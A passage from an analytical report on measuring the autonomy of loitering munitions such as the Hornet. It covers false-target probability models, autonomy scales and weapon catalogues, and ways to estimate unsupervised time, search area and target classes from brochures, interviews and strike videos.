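Jacques and Kish and colleagues give the same formula in different symbols. To get the chance of destroying the target, Jacques also multiplies by the probability that the attack succeeds. Kish and colleagues add a formula for mistakes when a real target is present:

chance of a mistaken attack = 1 − chance of attacking the real target − (1 − q) exp(−fS)

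The last term is the chance that the drone fails to recognise the real target and attacks nothing at all.

| Outcome for S = 50 km² and q = 0.9 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real target present: attacks it | 71% | 57% |
| Real target present: attacks something else | 23% | 39% |
| Real target present: attacks nothing | 6% | 4% |
| No real target present: attacks something else | 39% | 63% |

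Mistakes are more likely when there is no real target, because the drone keeps searching until it either makes a mistake or finishes the sweep. A commander who sends it to an area the enemy has already left therefore puts civilians there at greater risk.

More real targets have the opposite effect. Jacques also gives a formula for real targets scattered at random. With an average of five in the 50 square kilometres and f = 0.01, the formula gives an 89 percent chance of attacking a real target and a 10 percent chance of a mistaken attack. At f = 0.02, the chances are 81 and 18 percent. A drone tested on a range full of tanks would therefore look much more accurate than it would be in a nearly empty area.

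### What the Air Force researchers found

Jacques calculated the chance of success against a single target in 50 square kilometres, assuming that 80 percent of attacks on it would destroy it. The chance of success began to fall rapidly once the rate of mistaken attacks, f, exceeded 0.01 per square kilometre. For q = 0.9, the formula gives a 70 percent chance of success at f = 0.001, 57 percent at 0.01, 26 percent at 0.05 and 14 percent at 0.1.

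The threshold of 0.01 refers to mistaken attacks, not to false targets. If the software attacks one in twenty of the false targets it encounters, the threshold corresponds to 0.2 false targets per square kilometre, or ten in the whole area. The threshold also applies only to an area of this size, because the result depends on f multiplied by S. Over 500 square kilometres, the same fall would begin at about 0.001.

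In Kish and colleagues' example, the search area contains an average of 25 false targets. Each has about a 2.5 percent chance of being attacked, and the munition recognises the real target 72 percent of the time. The munition attacks the real target in 54 percent of searches and a false one in 32 percent. A low error probability for each object can add up to a high risk over the whole search.

Gillen examined how many munitions it would take to have an 80 percent chance of finding a missile launcher that drives away after firing. The number depended far more on the rate of mistaken attacks than on how reliably each munition recognised the launcher. Gillen also criticised an earlier study by RAND, a think tank, for simulating a battlefield without civilian vehicles or other clutter, which left the munitions nothing to attack by mistake.

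To check the formulas, Jacques simulated two munitions and found success rates within 5.5 percent of the calculated ones. Rosario reports that the formulas also agreed closely with a more detailed simulation by Michael Marlin, another student at the institute. Rufa (2007), in *Development of an Experimental Platform for Testing Autonomous UAV Guidance and Control*, checked them with a radio-controlled toy dump truck, fitted with a camera that told true targets from false ones by size and colour.

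The simulations support the formulas, but they scattered false targets in much the same way as the formulas assume, so they could not show whether real tractors and buses are scattered like that. Rufa's truck experiment tested recognition with a real camera, but on simple coloured objects.

### How the four quantities interact

Swept area grows in proportion to search duration, so doubling the time spent searching new ground has the same effect in the model as adding object classes that double f, the rate of mistaken attacks. In an area without real targets, either change raises the chance of a mistaken attack from 39 percent to 63 percent, and both together raise it to 86 percent.

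A drone that can sweep 50 square kilometres in an hour will still sweep only 50 in that time if the crew enlarges the search area from 50 to 400 square kilometres. The larger area mainly makes it less likely that the real target is in the part the drone sees.

| Size of the box | Attacks the real target | Attacks something else | Attacks nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km² | 71% | 23% | 6% |
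| 200 km² | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| 400 km² | 9% | 37% | 54% |

*One real target somewhere in the box, f = 0.01, q = 0.9, and 50 km² swept without overlap.*

The drone is three times as likely to attack the real target as something else in the smallest box, but four times as likely to attack something else in the largest. The chance of a mistake hardly changes between 200 and 400 square kilometres, although the commander has to foresee possible strikes over twice as much ground. The model therefore measures the risk of a mistaken attack but not how predictable the attack is, and predictability was the ICRC's main reason for limiting the area.

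In a small box, the drone flies over the same ground repeatedly, but the model assumes it sees each object once. In the supply truck example, the camera passes over 8.3 square kilometres in ten minutes, counting repeats, but only about 4.5 square kilometres of distinct ground. At f = 0.01, the chance of a mistake is 8 percent if every look at a parked tractor is a new chance to misjudge it, and 4 percent if the software always judges it the same way. Traffic raises the chance of a mistake because new vehicles keep replacing those the drone has already rejected.

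The original formulas omit unsupervised time because these munitions had no operator to stop an attack. A simple extension multiplies f by the share of mistakes that an operator fails to stop. Suppose an operator with a working link stops 80 percent of mistakes, and the drone resumes its search each time. At f = 0.01, the chance of a mistaken attack over 50 square kilometres falls from 39 to 10 percent. If the link fails halfway through the search, the chance is 26 percent.

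The 80 percent is only an assumption, and an operator with a few seconds to judge each image may stop far fewer mistakes. The extension also leaves out mistakes that arise after the drone has chosen the correct target, such as when a bus pulls up beside the target truck during the last 20 seconds.

### Vehicles cluster on roads

Most civilian vehicles are on roads, so a random scatter may suit them less well than it suits boulders in a desert. *Quantitative Limit Theorems for Cox-Poisson and Cox-Binomial Point Processes* (2025) describes a model, often used in research on radio links between vehicles, that draws random lines for the roads and then places vehicles at random along them. *Spatial and Temporal Analysis of Direct Communications from Static Devices* (2019) gives the density of vehicles in this model as the length of road per square kilometre multiplied by the number of vehicles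 per kilometre of road. For the 200-square-kilometre box around the highway, this is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 vehicles per square kilometre.

This average doesn't show the clustering. *Clustering comparison of point processes with applications to random geometric models* (2012) explains that clustered patterns of this kind leave a given area empty at least as often as a random scatter with the same average. A drone that ignores roads when choosing its path is therefore less likely to make a mistake than the basic formula predicts.

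Suppose a drone could take ten paths, each sweeping 50 square kilometres. One follows a highway where f is 0.1, and the other nine cross empty fields where f is zero. The average f is 0.01, so the basic formula gives a 39 percent chance of a mistake. The actual chance is 10 percent if the drone picks a path at random and 99 percent if it follows the highway.

Drones that hunt trucks are sent to the roads, so an average density over the whole box can badly understate their risk. Kish and colleagues' formulas account for this by letting the density vary along the flight. The calculation multiplies the f of each stretch by its area and adds the results, instead of multiplying one f by S. This largely solves the problem of clustering, provided someone knows how busy each road is.

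### Drones with the same software repeat each other's mistakes

Jacques gives an example with three types of false target, which the software mistakes for real ones 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time. The average over all the objects is 10 percent. But if one munition has already mistaken an unknown object for a target, the probability that a second munition will do the same is 14.5 percent, because the object probably belongs to a type that the software often mistakes for a target.

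If a second drone has to confirm each target before an attack, it matters whether the two drones' errors are independent. If they were, and each drone was wrong about 10 percent of the objects, both would be wrong about 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). In Jacques's example, both are wrong about 1.45 percent. The true figure could be much higher if both drones see the same tractor from the same angle, since identical software given nearly identical pictures will usually give the same answer. Jacques expected errors to be highly correlated between munitions that fly the same path in the same direction.

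Drones that search separate areas can also share a software weakness. Suppose ten drones each sweep 50 square kilometres with no real targets, using software that nobody has tested on the local model of tractor. If the software handles the tractor well, f is 0.002 and about one drone makes a mistaken attack. If it handles the tractor badly, f is 0.018 and about six do. The average f of 0.01 would give about four, which is wrong in both cases.

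### Densities are rarely known

The value of f depends on how many tractors, buses and delivery vans are in the area. Kish and colleagues write that all the relevant parameters can come from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle and from the sensor's specification, but an order of battle lists the enemy's units and equipment, not these other vehicles.

Jacques was more cautious and recommended repeating the calculation with different values. Test flights with the sensor can provide the error probabilities, but the densities depend on the place and the target. A search for a missile launcher in the desert will produce far fewer mistaken attacks than a search for a command van around a highway junction.

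If f could be anywhere between 0.003 and 0.03, the chance of a mistaken attack over 50 square kilometres is between 14 and 78 percent. Rosario advises overestimating the number of false targets when it is uncertain, so that the real risk is lower than the calculated one. This works only if the estimate includes every important type of object, because an omitted type adds nothing to the calculated f, however common it is.

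### A mistake can kill one person or forty

In the model, an attack on a rock counts the same as an attack on a full bus. The Air Force researchers mainly wanted to know whether the munition destroyed its target, and they saw a mistaken attack above all as a wasted munition. Rosario adds that a false target could be a hospital. Schulz expects enemies to mix decoys with real vehicles, and a mistaken attack on an empty decoy may harm nobody.

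Multiplying each chance of a mistake by the number of people in the object gives a better measure of the danger. Suppose two drones each have a 39 percent chance of a mistaken attack. The first mistakes only tractors for targets, each with one driver. For the second, one mistake in ten involves a bus with 40 people, and the rest involve tractors. On average, the first drone endangers 0.4 people per search and the second 1.9, nearly five times as many. This average still understates the difference, because only the second drone can hit 40 people at once.

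### Which rankings survive

Because the densities are so uncertain, a figure such as 39 percent is not a reliable forecast for a particular search. The model is more useful for comparing weapons in the same place. If two drones carry the same software and search the same kind of ground, the one that searches more of it and is allowed to attack more classes has at least as high a risk of a mistaken attack. This is true at any density, because adding area or classes never lowers fS.

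The ranking becomes uncertain if one drone searches more ground and the other is allowed to attack more classes. In the next table, one drone sweeps 100 square kilometres and is allowed to attack only tanks, while the other sweeps 10 square kilometres and is allowed to attack tanks and trucks. The error probabilities are the same as before, no real targets are present, and the software never mistakes a tractor for a truck.

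| Place | Tanks only, 100 km² | Tanks and trucks, 10 km² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 civilian trucks per km² | 63% | 89% |
| 0.02 civilian trucks per km² | 42% | 20% |

*Chance of a mistaken attack, with 0.1 tractors per km² in both places.*

The drone with the longer list of target classes is more dangerous where trucks are common, even though it searches a tenth as much ground, but the drone with the larger search area is more dangerous where trucks are rare. A composite autonomy score that assigns fixed points to area, duration and classes would rank the two drones the same way in both places, so its ranking would be wrong in one of them.

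## Existing autonomy scales and weapon catalogues

Engineers have been proposing ways to score machine autonomy for about three decades. Most of their scales describe how a person and a machine divide the work, while catalogues of strike drones mainly describe the aircraft. Both tend to leave out search area and unsupervised time.

### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known scale has three levels. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists them as human control (human in the loop), autonomous action under human monitoring (on the loop) and autonomous action without a human (out of the loop). It calls such classifications "general but not specific".

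The Hornet, the drone that hunts trucks on Russian supply roads, can be placed on any of the three levels, depending on how it is used. Under Azov's policy it is on level 1, because an operator chooses the target. It would be on level 2 if the software chose the target while an operator watched, and on level 3 if the link then failed. Like the label "fully autonomous", the level does not depend on how large an area the drone searches or for how long.

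A weapon can operate at two levels of autonomy in a single flight. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy. The Mini Harpy can reportedly attack a radar autonomously using its radio seeker, but an operator guides it to targets it detects only by camera.

The scale also leaves out how many drones share one operator. Bode and Watts quote the Polish manufacturer WB Group's claim that one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once. If each of the ten needed approval once a minute, the operator would have six seconds per decision, and all ten would still count as "human in the loop".

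### The three axes of ALFUS

A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a broader framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). Its three axes are human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes metrics for each axis and discusses military uses. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* notes that ALFUS is a model for combining test results into a level, not a test itself.

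In its automatic mode, the Hornet would rate high on human independence. Its mission is fairly simple, since it follows a road, recognises a vehicle and dives. Civilian traffic and painted trucks make the environment harder. If the crew sent the same drone over an empty desert, its environmental rating would fall, but the software would be just as free to choose a target.

A machine scores higher on ALFUS if it can cope with difficult surroundings, such as traffic. This suits an engineer who wants to know what a robot can do, but a commander may see traffic mainly as a source of mistaken attacks.

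One assessor could include search area and duration under mission complexity, while another might leave them out. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, object that ALFUS characterises neither tasks nor environments and that its metrics lack a quantitative interpretation. Two assessors could therefore rate the same Hornet differently without either making a mistake.

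### Numbered levels and formulas

Gyagenda and Roth propose a scale from 0 to 9. At level 3, the system suggests an action and carries it out after an operator approves or changes it. At level 4, it acts by itself under continuous supervision. At levels 6 to 9, it has no external operator. The Hornet would be at level 3 under Azov's policy and at level 4 if it chose targets while an operator watched.

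Without an operator, its level would depend on how precisely and quickly it works. Gyagenda and Roth measure the reliability of each capability as

reliability = required variance / actual variance

where variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the Hornet has to locate trucks to within a typical error of 10 metres. If it achieves 5 metres, its reliability is 100 / 25 = 4, and it passes. If it achieves only 20 metres, it fails, and the formula sets its reliability to zero. Better software can thus raise the drone's level without allowing it to choose a single additional target.

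Sorting aircraft into autonomy levels is difficult. Gyagenda and Roth report an earlier test of ten frameworks on six uncrewed aircraft. Only four could be used to classify all six, and only one of those gave unambiguous results. Even that framework did not distinguish an aircraft that could act unsupervised from a supervised one or a purely remote-controlled one.

One of the formulas in their review comes close to measuring unsupervised time:

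score = C × (control bits / total message bits)^−i × (contact time / mission time)^−j

C, i and j are constants. A drone scores higher the less of the mission it spends in contact with people. Setting C and j to 1 and i to 0 shows the effect of contact time alone.

The supply truck attack lasted up to 1,550 seconds. If the link fails when the drone reaches the road, contact time is 900 seconds and the score is 1,550 / 900 = 1.72. If the link instead fails for 650 seconds on the way to the road and then works until impact, the score is still 1.72, although the operator can supervise the whole search and dive. Unsupervised time is 650 seconds in the first case and close to zero in the second, because it depends on when contact is lost as well as for how long.

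### Inferring a level from behaviour

All these scales require knowledge of the drone's design or its operator's role, which an enemy or an outside investigator may not have. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes inferring the level of autonomy from how a machine moves.

The method needs a table of how people perform the same actions. An observer records the machine's actions in order and counts the changes needed to turn that sequence into the human one. This count is the edit distance. Suppose a human pilot would turn, climb, turn and dive, while the drone turns twice, climbs and dives. Replacing two actions makes the sequences match, so the distance is 2 if each replacement counts as one. On Pittman's example scale, a score of 2.0 to 2.9 is level 2 of 5, and higher scores correspond to higher levels.

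The result is a minimum, because a machine may be able to do more than it has shown. A Hornet that chose a truck by itself might score zero, which corresponds to level 1, if it then dived the way a pilot would. A pilot struggling with a poor video link could fly so erratically that the drone appeared highly autonomous.

The method also leaves out any action missing from the human table, so it discards the movements that would most clearly suggest a machine was flying. Pittman presents it as a theoretical framework and reports no trial. The method doesn't estimate any of the four quantities, although an observer who recorded a drone's path could at least time its search.

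### Defining a weapon by function and level

Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026, draft dated 3 November) argues against treating all autonomous weapons as one class. Its basic definition is a machine-based weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add terms to suit their purpose, such as "autonomy of level n" in "functions x, y, z" and whether the weapon attacks people or objects.

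Lundgren and Wood suggest using the six steps that the US military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess as the functions. The Hornet's software can find a truck, fix its position, track it and fly the final attack, while Azov's policy leaves the targeting decision to a person. In automatic mode, the software makes that decision too. The scheme shows that targeting is the one function that has moved from a person to the software, which a general level for the whole drone would not show.

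However, it leaves users to define the scale behind "level n", and it puts trucks, radars and petrol stations in the same category of objects. It has no standard term for time or area, but Lundgren and Wood invite users to add terms, so a fuller description of the Hornet could include "within 10 square kilometres, for up to 90 minutes".

They also give an example of how a definition can exclude weapons from the autonomous category. In 2017, the British defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Under such a high threshold, a drone that searched a whole province for trucks might not count as autonomous. Measuring its search area in square kilometres would leave less room for such exclusions.

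### What the catalogues record

Watts and Bode's catalogue, which accompanies Bode and Watts's report, covers 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. It has fields for range, endurance, sensors, warhead and target type, and three autonomy fields covering attack, flight and human control over targeting. It has no field for lock-on distance or search area, though the Harpy entry mentions a "loitering area" without giving its size.

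The researchers used material from manufacturers and defence ministries where possible, and otherwise relied on news reports, other catalogues and social media. They warn that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy in their marketing and play it down before the United Nations. They therefore wrote descriptions instead of assigning codes, so that they could keep qualifications a yes-or-no code would remove. For example, they write that the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese radar-hunting drone, can "possibly" attack without direct human supervision.

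The same entry allows a rough estimate of search duration. The Chien Hsiang has a range of 1,000 kilometres and an endurance of five hours, and officials say it can loiter for more than 500 kilometres if it loses a radar's signal. If range and endurance describe the same flight, the drone flies at 200 km/h and could loiter for at least two and a half hours until the radar comes back on.

In *Performance analysis and design of loitering munitions*, Voskuijl (2021) of the Netherlands Defence Academy compiled a larger database to relate the design of these aircraft to their performance. It covers 52 designs from 16 countries and records weight, dimensions, endurance and communication range, but not target type. At least 38 of the designs have an endurance figure.

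| Quantity | Watts and Bode, 24 designs | Voskuijl, 52 designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised time | Not a field; some information on abort functions | Not a field |
| Search area | Not a field; range gives a rough outer limit | Not a field; communication range only |
| Search duration | Endurance, including the flight to the area | Endurance, including the flight to the area |
| Object classes | Types of target | Not a field |

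Endurance is thus the only one of these measures that both catalogues record systematically, and their figures for the Harpy differ. Watts and Bode list nine hours. Voskuijl lists two hours for the original and nine for the Harpy NG, which supports the view that the nine-hour figure belongs to the newer version.

Endurance can also be a poor guide to search duration. The Samad-3, a drone used by Yemen's Houthi movement, has the longest endurance in Voskuijl's database, at nearly 13 and a half hours. Voskuijl simulated its 2019 attack on a Saudi oil refinery 1,234 kilometres away, assuming that it followed a predefined path. A drone flying such a path to a fixed target has a search duration of zero.

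A heavier warhead also reduces endurance. Voskuijl lists the Ukrainian RAM with a warhead of 2 to 4 kilograms and an endurance of 60 to 30 minutes, presumably longer with the lighter warhead. According to Bode and Watts, the Israeli Spike Firefly can fly for 30 minutes instead of 15, but only if a second battery replaces the warhead.

Voskuijl fitted formulas that could fill some of the gaps in the database. For drones with rotors, the formula is

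endurance in minutes = 7.16 × (weight in kilograms)^0.72

The formula gives 27 minutes for the 6.3-kilogram Kargu and 29 for the 6.8-kilogram Kargu-2. The database lists 15 and 30 minutes, so the formula is close for the Kargu-2 but gives nearly double the listed figure for the Kargu. It is based on only four aircraft, and a researcher who used it to fill in a missing value could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

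A drone's speed is often unpublished, but its weight and wings limit how slowly it can fly. Voskuijl gives the standard formula

v = √(2W / (ρSC))

where W is the drone's weight in newtons, S the wing area, ρ the density of the air and C the lift coefficient, typically 0.3 to 0.6 in cruise. For the Hero-30, which weighs 3 kilograms and has 0.08 square metres of wing, this gives about 114 to 161 km/h. With a camera view half a kilometre wide, its 30-minute flight could sweep at most 28 to 40 square kilometres.

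### Target type is not the same as object class

Watts and Bode's target types come closest to a list of object classes, but they describe what a weapon is designed to attack. For example, the Hero-30's manufacturer calls it "ideal for anti-personnel missions", which means the warhead is suited to attacking people. That description does not show that the software can recognise a person, let alone choose one without an operator.

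Sorting each drone by its main target type creates further problems. The catalogue classifies the Warmate as an anti-personnel weapon, while a table in the accompanying report classifies it as an anti-armour weapon. Both classifications are defensible, because the Warmate can carry a warhead for either purpose. According to Bode and Watts, 14 of the 24 drones can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, including two that they classify as anti-armour weapons.

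Any trend in the catalogue also depends on which drones it includes. Watts and Bode left out Iranian designs such as the Shahed-136 because information was scarce and they were unsure whether these were loitering munitions. They included drones that never entered service, such as the cancelled British Fire Shadow. Their sources date from January 2023 or earlier, so the catalogue predates the Hornet.

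Other researchers have coded autonomy across a wider range of weapons. Bode and Watts describe two examples. In a 2017 study, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) mapped autonomy in 381 systems. Heather Roff coded 18 "autonomous" capabilities in 284 weapon systems, but by 2023 the university hosting the dataset appeared to have removed it, which makes the coding harder to check.

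In 2021, Daan Kayser of the Dutch peace organisation PAX examined ten weapon systems, four of them loitering munitions. Bode and Watts credit this study with showing a trend towards longer operation, larger areas and more types of target. The four quantities are meant to measure these three changes, among others, but four loitering munitions are too few to establish how quickly the changes are happening or whether they happen together.

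### One score or four values

A single score would make such trends easier to show. Researchers could use it to rank all 24 drones in a catalogue and plot each year's new models on one graph, and lawmakers could set a limit on it. But someone has to decide how much each quantity counts. Gyagenda and Roth list weights of 50 percent for capability, 25 for reliability, 15 for responsiveness and 10 for the environment. They took these weights from a scheme for human jobs, and there is no obvious reason to use them for strike drones.

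A simple score could add one point each time a quantity doubles and subtract one each time it halves. In an invented example, a drone's newer version searches a smaller area but flies unsupervised for longer.

| Quantity | Older version | Newer version | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised time | 10 s | 40 s | +2 |
| Search area | 400 km² | 100 km² | −2 |
| Search duration | 2 hours | 2 hours | 0 |
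| Total | | | 0 |

The score is unchanged. It would rise by two points if unsupervised time counted double and fall by two if search area did, so whether it indicates wider or narrower autonomy depends only on the weights.

Object classes fit even less well, because adding "person" to a list of vehicles does not double anything. If the operator picks the target, a score that multiplies the quantities cannot distinguish a drone that then flies unsupervised for one second from one that does so for 100, because both score zero. The false-target model avoids arbitrary weights by combining area, time and classes into the chance of a mistaken attack, but each result applies to only one place.

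Gyagenda and Roth report a level as well as a score because one number can mislead. In their example of two imaginary self-driving cars, car A scores 27.5 on motorways and car B scores 23.5, but car B can also drive in built-up areas, where car A is not reliable enough.

People can also manipulate a score once something depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. California measures self-driving cars partly by how often a human has to take over, and Gyagenda and Roth point out that a company can lower this rate by testing on easy roads or in good weather. A drone manufacturer facing a limit on a combined score could shorten the advertised search duration so that it can add another object class and stay within the limit.

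The alternative is a profile that lists each value separately, as Bae and colleagues do for groups of cooperating vehicles. In their example, a person divides up the mission and checks which vehicle suits which task, the vehicles assign and order the tasks themselves, and a person monitors any later changes. They write the result as A1-B1-C3-D3-E2, where each letter is a function and each number is its level on the three-level scale. The average is 2, "human on the loop", but only one of the five functions is at that level.

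A profile of the four quantities would show such differences, and a law could set a separate limit for each quantity. Its main drawback is that it often cannot rank two drones. One drone clearly has more machine authority than another only if it is at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. If the four measures varied independently and each could be ordered from low to high, this rule would rank only one pair of drones in eight. In practice the share is probably higher, because drones that fly longer can usually also search a larger area.

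A profile also takes more work to compile. With separate values for capability, permission and use, each drone needs 12 entries, and many would be blank. In a capability profile based on Watts and Bode's catalogue, the Harpy would have a search duration of less than nine hours and object classes of radars and air-defence systems, but its unsupervised time and search area would be unknown. A single score would require guessing both unknown values, and readers would see only the total.

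## Reading the values from documents, video and wreckage

Manufacturers publish only a few of the 12 values in such a profile. Researchers have to get the rest from interviews, attack videos, radio recordings and drone wreckage. The table lists the most that each kind of source can normally provide.

| Source | Unsupervised time | Search area | Search duration | Object classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
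| Brochure | Longest hands-off time | Reachable area | Endurance | Advertised targets |
| Patent or paper | – | – | – | Classes in a test |
| Interview | Rules and habits | Area in the orders | Time in the orders | Permitted targets |
| Attack video | Often to within seconds | – | Only if uncut | Labels on the screen |
| Radio recording | When the signal stopped | – | – | – |
| Wreckage | Whether a link was possible | Reachable area | Battery life | – |
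| Recovered software | Rules for a lost link | Stored boundary | Stored time limit | Stored list |

### Brochures, tenders and patents

Brochures and most industry claims to the press describe what a drone can do in good conditions. A source told the Russian state news agency TASS that early versions of the Boomerang drone could lock on within 200 metres, and newer ones from up to 1 kilometre. At 100 km/h, that would raise hands-off time from 7 seconds to 36. "Up to 1 kilometre" doesn't specify the weather, the size of the target or how often the lock-on worked. The source said operators can still move the aim point, for example to a tank's track, but did not say whether they can call off the attack.

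Comparing a drone's published figures can show that they don't match. Euromaidan Press gives the Hornet an endurance of up to two hours and a range of up to 150 kilometres, but at its cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h, the drone would cover 200 to 240 kilometres in two hours. The range figure may allow 30 to 45 minutes for searching, or the figures may describe different versions. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source who put the range at more than 200 kilometres, which fits the two-hour endurance better.

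Some manufacturers announce abilities that they never deliver. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Two years later, it said it would develop swarm software with another manufacturer. CSIS found no public evidence that any armed force had received such a swarm. Kronshtadt also described its large Orion drone as gaining autonomy in stages, but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing that recognition software usually needs.

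A tender or an official test shows what the buyer wants. The Ukrainian defence ministry's September test required drones to lock on from at least 500 metres, so passing it does not show a drone's maximum lock-on range. Letters between companies and ministries can show when a plan began. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN, reports that a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros told Russia's defence ministry in 2023 about talks on a guidance system for FPV drones. The talks are evidence of interest in the system, but they do not show that it worked.

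A patent can describe a method and sometimes name the objects it recognises, but its owner need not have built anything. The study names a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology who spoke in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without satellites. His name later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment, finding objects from images and guiding aircraft. Scientific papers usually report tests, though on pictures that the researchers chose themselves.

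### Interviews

Interviews can reveal what a crew's orders allowed, which wreckage can't. The Azov officer, for example, explained that operators choose the Hornet's targets. Soldiers may also describe failures that a promotional video would probably leave out. A pilot in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade told RBC-Ukraine that about half of the unit's first 20 strikes with the TFL-1 guidance module succeeded, though with so few attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent.

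A detail in an interview can also lead to other documents. An operator of the Russian Lancet said that during the final approach he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira". CSIS searched for the name and found software called IRRA in descriptions of the same manufacturer's civilian drones, which use it to look for fires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure. CSIS concluded that the Lancet probably uses the same software. The similar names are a good lead, but the civilian descriptions do not show which military vehicles the Lancet can recognise.

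People often use "autonomous" for very different things. For *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew. The unit's deputy commander for drones said that the Hornet's target detection, guidance and impact were fully automated. On the mission Okunev describes, however, the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle before the drone locks on and guides itself. The commander was describing what the drone can do. The mission is evidence of how it is used, though only by one crew with a journalist present.

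Questions about particular moments in a flight work better than questions about labels such as "autonomous". An interviewer can ask when the operator last touched the controls, what the drone does if the video freezes, and how long it searches before it stops. The answers give hands-off time, unsupervised time and search duration.

### Timing an attack from video

A video can give some of these times without relying on anyone's memory. In one case, Russian forces reportedly intercepted the video signal of a Ukrainian FPV drone, and a Telegram channel published the recording. Euromaidan Press, citing Defense Express, describes the on-screen display. Early in the flight, the warning RXLOSS appears several times, indicating that the link to the pilot is blocked or weak. At 46 seconds, the display shows RCSMOOTHING, a function that smooths the pilot's steering commands. At 56 seconds, a guidance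 menu appears, along with a message that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. By 1:02, the drone has locked on, and the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking".

The pilot gives no further input, so hands-off time runs from lock-on to impact. Suppose the drone hits its target at 1:10. Lock-on came after the menu appeared at 0:56 and no later than 1:02, so hands-off time is between 8 and 14 seconds. Anyone with the recording can narrow this range by finding the first frame that shows "Attacking". At 30 frames a second, this reduces the error to well under a tenth of a second.

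To estimate unsupervised time, the viewer has to watch for the RXLOSS warning after lock-on. If the warning returned at 1:06 and stayed, the pilot could not have stopped the attack during the last 4 seconds, and unsupervised time would be between 4 and 14 seconds. If it never returned, the range would be 0 to 14 seconds, because the recording doesn't show whether the system has an abort command. Picture quality doesn't help narrow the range, since the Russian receiver may have had a better or worse view than the pilot.

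Many recordings stop before impact because the signal fails or an editor cuts the ending. The target's growing size on the screen shows how much of the flight is missing:

time left = Δt × h₁ / (h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ is the target's height in pixels at one moment, and h₂ is its height Δt seconds later. If a truck grows from 40 to 50 pixels in one second, the drone has 1 × 40 / 10 = 4 seconds left after the second measurement. The formula needs neither the drone's speed nor the distance, but it assumes that the closing speed is constant and the camera doesn't zoom.

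Editors may also cut or speed up the middle of a video. Many FPV displays include a flight timer, and a jump from 4:10 to 4:25 between consecutive frames shows that 15 seconds are missing. A video without a visible timer gives only a minimum search duration.

On-screen labels and frames can reveal which classes of object the software recognises. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* describes a 2024 video in which the software marks people in green while the display reads PREPARE, so it can evidently recognise people. The crosshairs then move onto one person, the mode changes to TRACKING, and that person's outline turns red. Militarnyi thought the tracking was probably automatic, but the pilot might have locked on by hand. If so, the drone had no authority to choose a person itself.

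The way a drone flies can also cast doubt on a manufacturer's claim. ZALA said its Lancet drone had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and described improvements in the Lancet's automatic final guidance. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. This was an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and better software might make automatic guidance harder to tell from human piloting.

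### What 13 Hornet videos leave open

France 24's investigation of the Hornet, republished by Modern Ghana, examined 13 strike videos from several Ukrainian units. Nine of the strikes took place more than 80 kilometres from the front line. Investigators can establish location well from video by matching roads and buildings with satellite images. A strike 80 kilometres behind the front shows that the drone can fly at least that far, which can be compared with the maximum range in a brochure.

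In the videos, a red square repeatedly marks a truck before the drone dives at it. The square could appear whether an operator approved the truck or the software chose it, so the investigators could not determine what part AI played in the decision. Neither the manufacturer nor the Ukrainian army clarified this. The drone's identity can also be an inference. Militarnyi's *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones* links footage over Mariupol to the Hornet partly because the display resembles one in earlier videos.

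More information about these 13 attacks would still not show how crews normally use the drone. Even if the videos were a random sample and operators had chosen the target in all 13, the software could still be choosing the target in up to 21 percent of all attacks. At that rate, about one in twenty samples of 13 would contain no attack in which the software chose the target. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026, according to Rozouvan, so even 1 percent would be more than 100 attacks.

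Published onboard videos are a biased sample. A Hornet's camera is destroyed on impact, so its pictures have to reach the ground by radio during the flight. The videos therefore come only from drones with a working video link, and attacks that nobody could watch are missing. The ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, for example, reportedly sent back no video. Estimates of unsupervised time from published videos will be too low, however many videos a researcher collects.

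### Published videos mostly show hits

Armed forces also choose which recordings to release. The Hornet unit's deputy commander told Okunev that in an information war "both sides inflate their successes". Suppose a unit publishes 30 percent of its hits and 1 percent of its misses. Hits will make up 97 percent of its published videos if half of its attacks succeed, and 99 percent if 80 percent succeed, so it is nearly impossible to tell from the videos which success rate is correct.

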